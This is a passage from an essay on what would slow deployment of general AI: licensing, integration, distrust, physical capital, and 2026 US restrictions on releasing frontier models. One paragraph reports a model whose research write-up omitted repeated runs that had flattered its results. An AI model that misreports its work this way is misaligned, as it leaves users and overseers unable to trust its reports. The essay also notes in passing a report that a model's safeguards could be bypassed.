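*Licensing* is the friction that greater ability would reduce least. General AI might pass every professional exam and still not be allowed to sign a report that the law reserves for a doctor. Competition between states can loosen such rules. Arizona attracted self-driving companies while California was stricter, and Vara's software may now clear normal mammograms in Europe, which could embarrass American regulators if it works well. But this pressure is strongest for work that can be done elsewhere. A company can buy its software from a country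 with looser rules, while a hospital patient usually needs treatment where she is.

AI might also help change the rules. The AI Futures Project expects superhuman AI to help companies influence bureaucracies to cut red tape, and cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week. Officials who use AI to draft documents may work faster, but they don't necessarily want to give up their authority. Legislatures also have to weigh the interests of professionals who would lose their jobs.

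General AI would speed up its own deployment most by doing the work of *integration*. OpenAI now sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its models into their work, and general AI could do those engineers' jobs. Suppose connecting AI to a hospital's systems takes 10,000 hours of engineering. Five engineers each working 2,000 hours a year would need a year. If the work divides neatly, 500 copies of an AI could finish it in 20 hours. The hospital would then be waiting mainly for its own managers to approve access to patient records.

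Organisational change is slower, because people have to agree to new roles and some of them will lose out. AI can't make them agree, but a new firm that uses AI from the start has nothing to reorganise and could undercut its older rivals. This would work better in accounting than in hospital care, where a new firm needs buildings and permits.

*Distrust* should fade as general AI builds a good record, but some records take years to build. The MASAI trial had to follow women for two years after screening to count the cancers that screening had missed, and greater intelligence would not have shortened that wait. Each new model also makes the old record weaker evidence, as Koopman argued about Waymo's software, so a developer that improves its AI every few months may never have a long record for the current version.

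Some distrust would also be reasonable. In Epoch AI's research test, one model's write-up omitted the repeated runs that had made its results look better. A general AI could be very capable and still mislead its users. Customers who suspected this would want a person to check its work. Competition could push firms to stop checking too early, since a careless firm gains customers until something goes wrong.

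A system that fails in rare situations lacks an ability, so the *long tail* isn't strictly a friction. General AI would have that ability, but its makers would still have to prove it. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles without a death applies to any software driver, however good. A fleet of 10,000 cars driving day and night could cover that distance in about 46 days, but someone would have to allow that many unproven cars on the road.

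Society requires much less proof of competence from people than from machines. A teenager gets a driving licence after a short test because examiners assume that anyone who can drive round town can also cope with a fallen tree. If general AI shows the same flexibility in thousands of other jobs, regulators might eventually make the same assumption about it. They have no reason to assume this of a narrow system, so generality could shorten the delay before deployment.

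*Physical capital* is the clearest limit that would remain if every law changed tomorrow. Robotaxis could do a tenth of American driving only after manufacturers had built millions of them. Even AI that does computer work needs chips and electricity. Amodei said a data centre takes a year or two to build, and that a company which ordered enough computing power for tenfold growth would go bankrupt if revenue grew only fivefold. A careful company therefore orders less than it hopes to need, so uncertainty about demand slows construction further.

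Byrnes thinks shortages wouldn't last. In the comments on *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, he argued that general AI would redesign products around any scarce part, and that there is plenty of open land for solar panels, which are easy to permit if they stay off the grid. Human brains show that intelligence needs no rare materials. A critic answered that the slowest input would still limit the pace, and that switching to a different kind of computing would take many sequential steps. Byrnes is probably right about the long run, because brains already work without rare materials. But nobody knows how to build a computer from materials as common as the brain's, so for the first few years general AI would have to rely on much the same chip factories and power equipment as today's AI. It could speed up their construction by planning the work better, and later by controlling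 robots, once there were enough of them.

### Frictions that grow with ability

So far the third premise has looked too pessimistic about AI, because general AI could remove several of the old frictions. But more capable AI can also face frictions that weaker AI never did. In 2026, for example, the American government began to restrict the release of the strongest models.

In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework for such models and expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The Brennan Center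 (2026) describes the controls as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone, presumably because a public website can't check every user's nationality. It restored them on 1 July.

The withdrawal affected other companies too. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told the government who those partners were. The administration approved a wider launch on 8 July. It reportedly finished its framework in early August but kept it secret. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered.

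The government had weak legal grounds for this. Just Security pointed out in June that mandatory licensing would need a statute, existing or new, and expected courts to block any attempt without one. A Harvard Law Review essay calls export law a poor fit, partly because the administration had repealed the rule that would have put model weights on the control list. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test and apparently began with a report from Amazon that someone could get around the model's safeguards. OpenAI still complied with the later request. Evidently, a friction can arise in days without a new law if companies fear what the government might do to them.

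The delays were short, at 19 days for Anthropic's models and 12 for the wider launch of GPT-5.6. If every new model waited a month, customers would always be a month behind, which would hardly change the speed of a takeoff. But the government acted because of what Mythos could do. An AI that could also design weapons or run a large company without people would give officials more reason to intervene, and perhaps to restrict its use to themselves and a few trusted firms.

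Competition between states creates pressure to shorten these delays. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the limits could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals sell competing models abroad. A government that fears falling behind may approve models quickly, or restrict the public version while its own agencies use the full one. If the leading countries agreed on common limits, this pressure would weaken and the delays could become much longer.

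Public opposition may also grow as AI becomes more capable. A tool that reads one kind of scan worries some radiologists, while general AI would threaten the jobs of most people who work at a computer. One commenter on *Big tech transitions* imagined voters turning the current hostility to immigration into a worldwide ban on AI, but didn't expect this to happen. The Center for American Progress sees growing distrust of AI already showing up as anger at data centres. Local opposition could slow their construction even where national law permits it. But people would also give up more by refusing a more capable AI. A hospital that could save less than 1% of its budget by replacing radiologists has little reason to fight for a change in the law. It would have a much stronger reason if AI could do most of its office work too.

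Limits on release may have the least effect on AI companies' own research. A developer can keep using a model it isn't allowed to sell, unless the limits also cover internal use. Export controls might partly restrict internal use, because American law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even inside the United States, and AI companies employ many foreign researchers.
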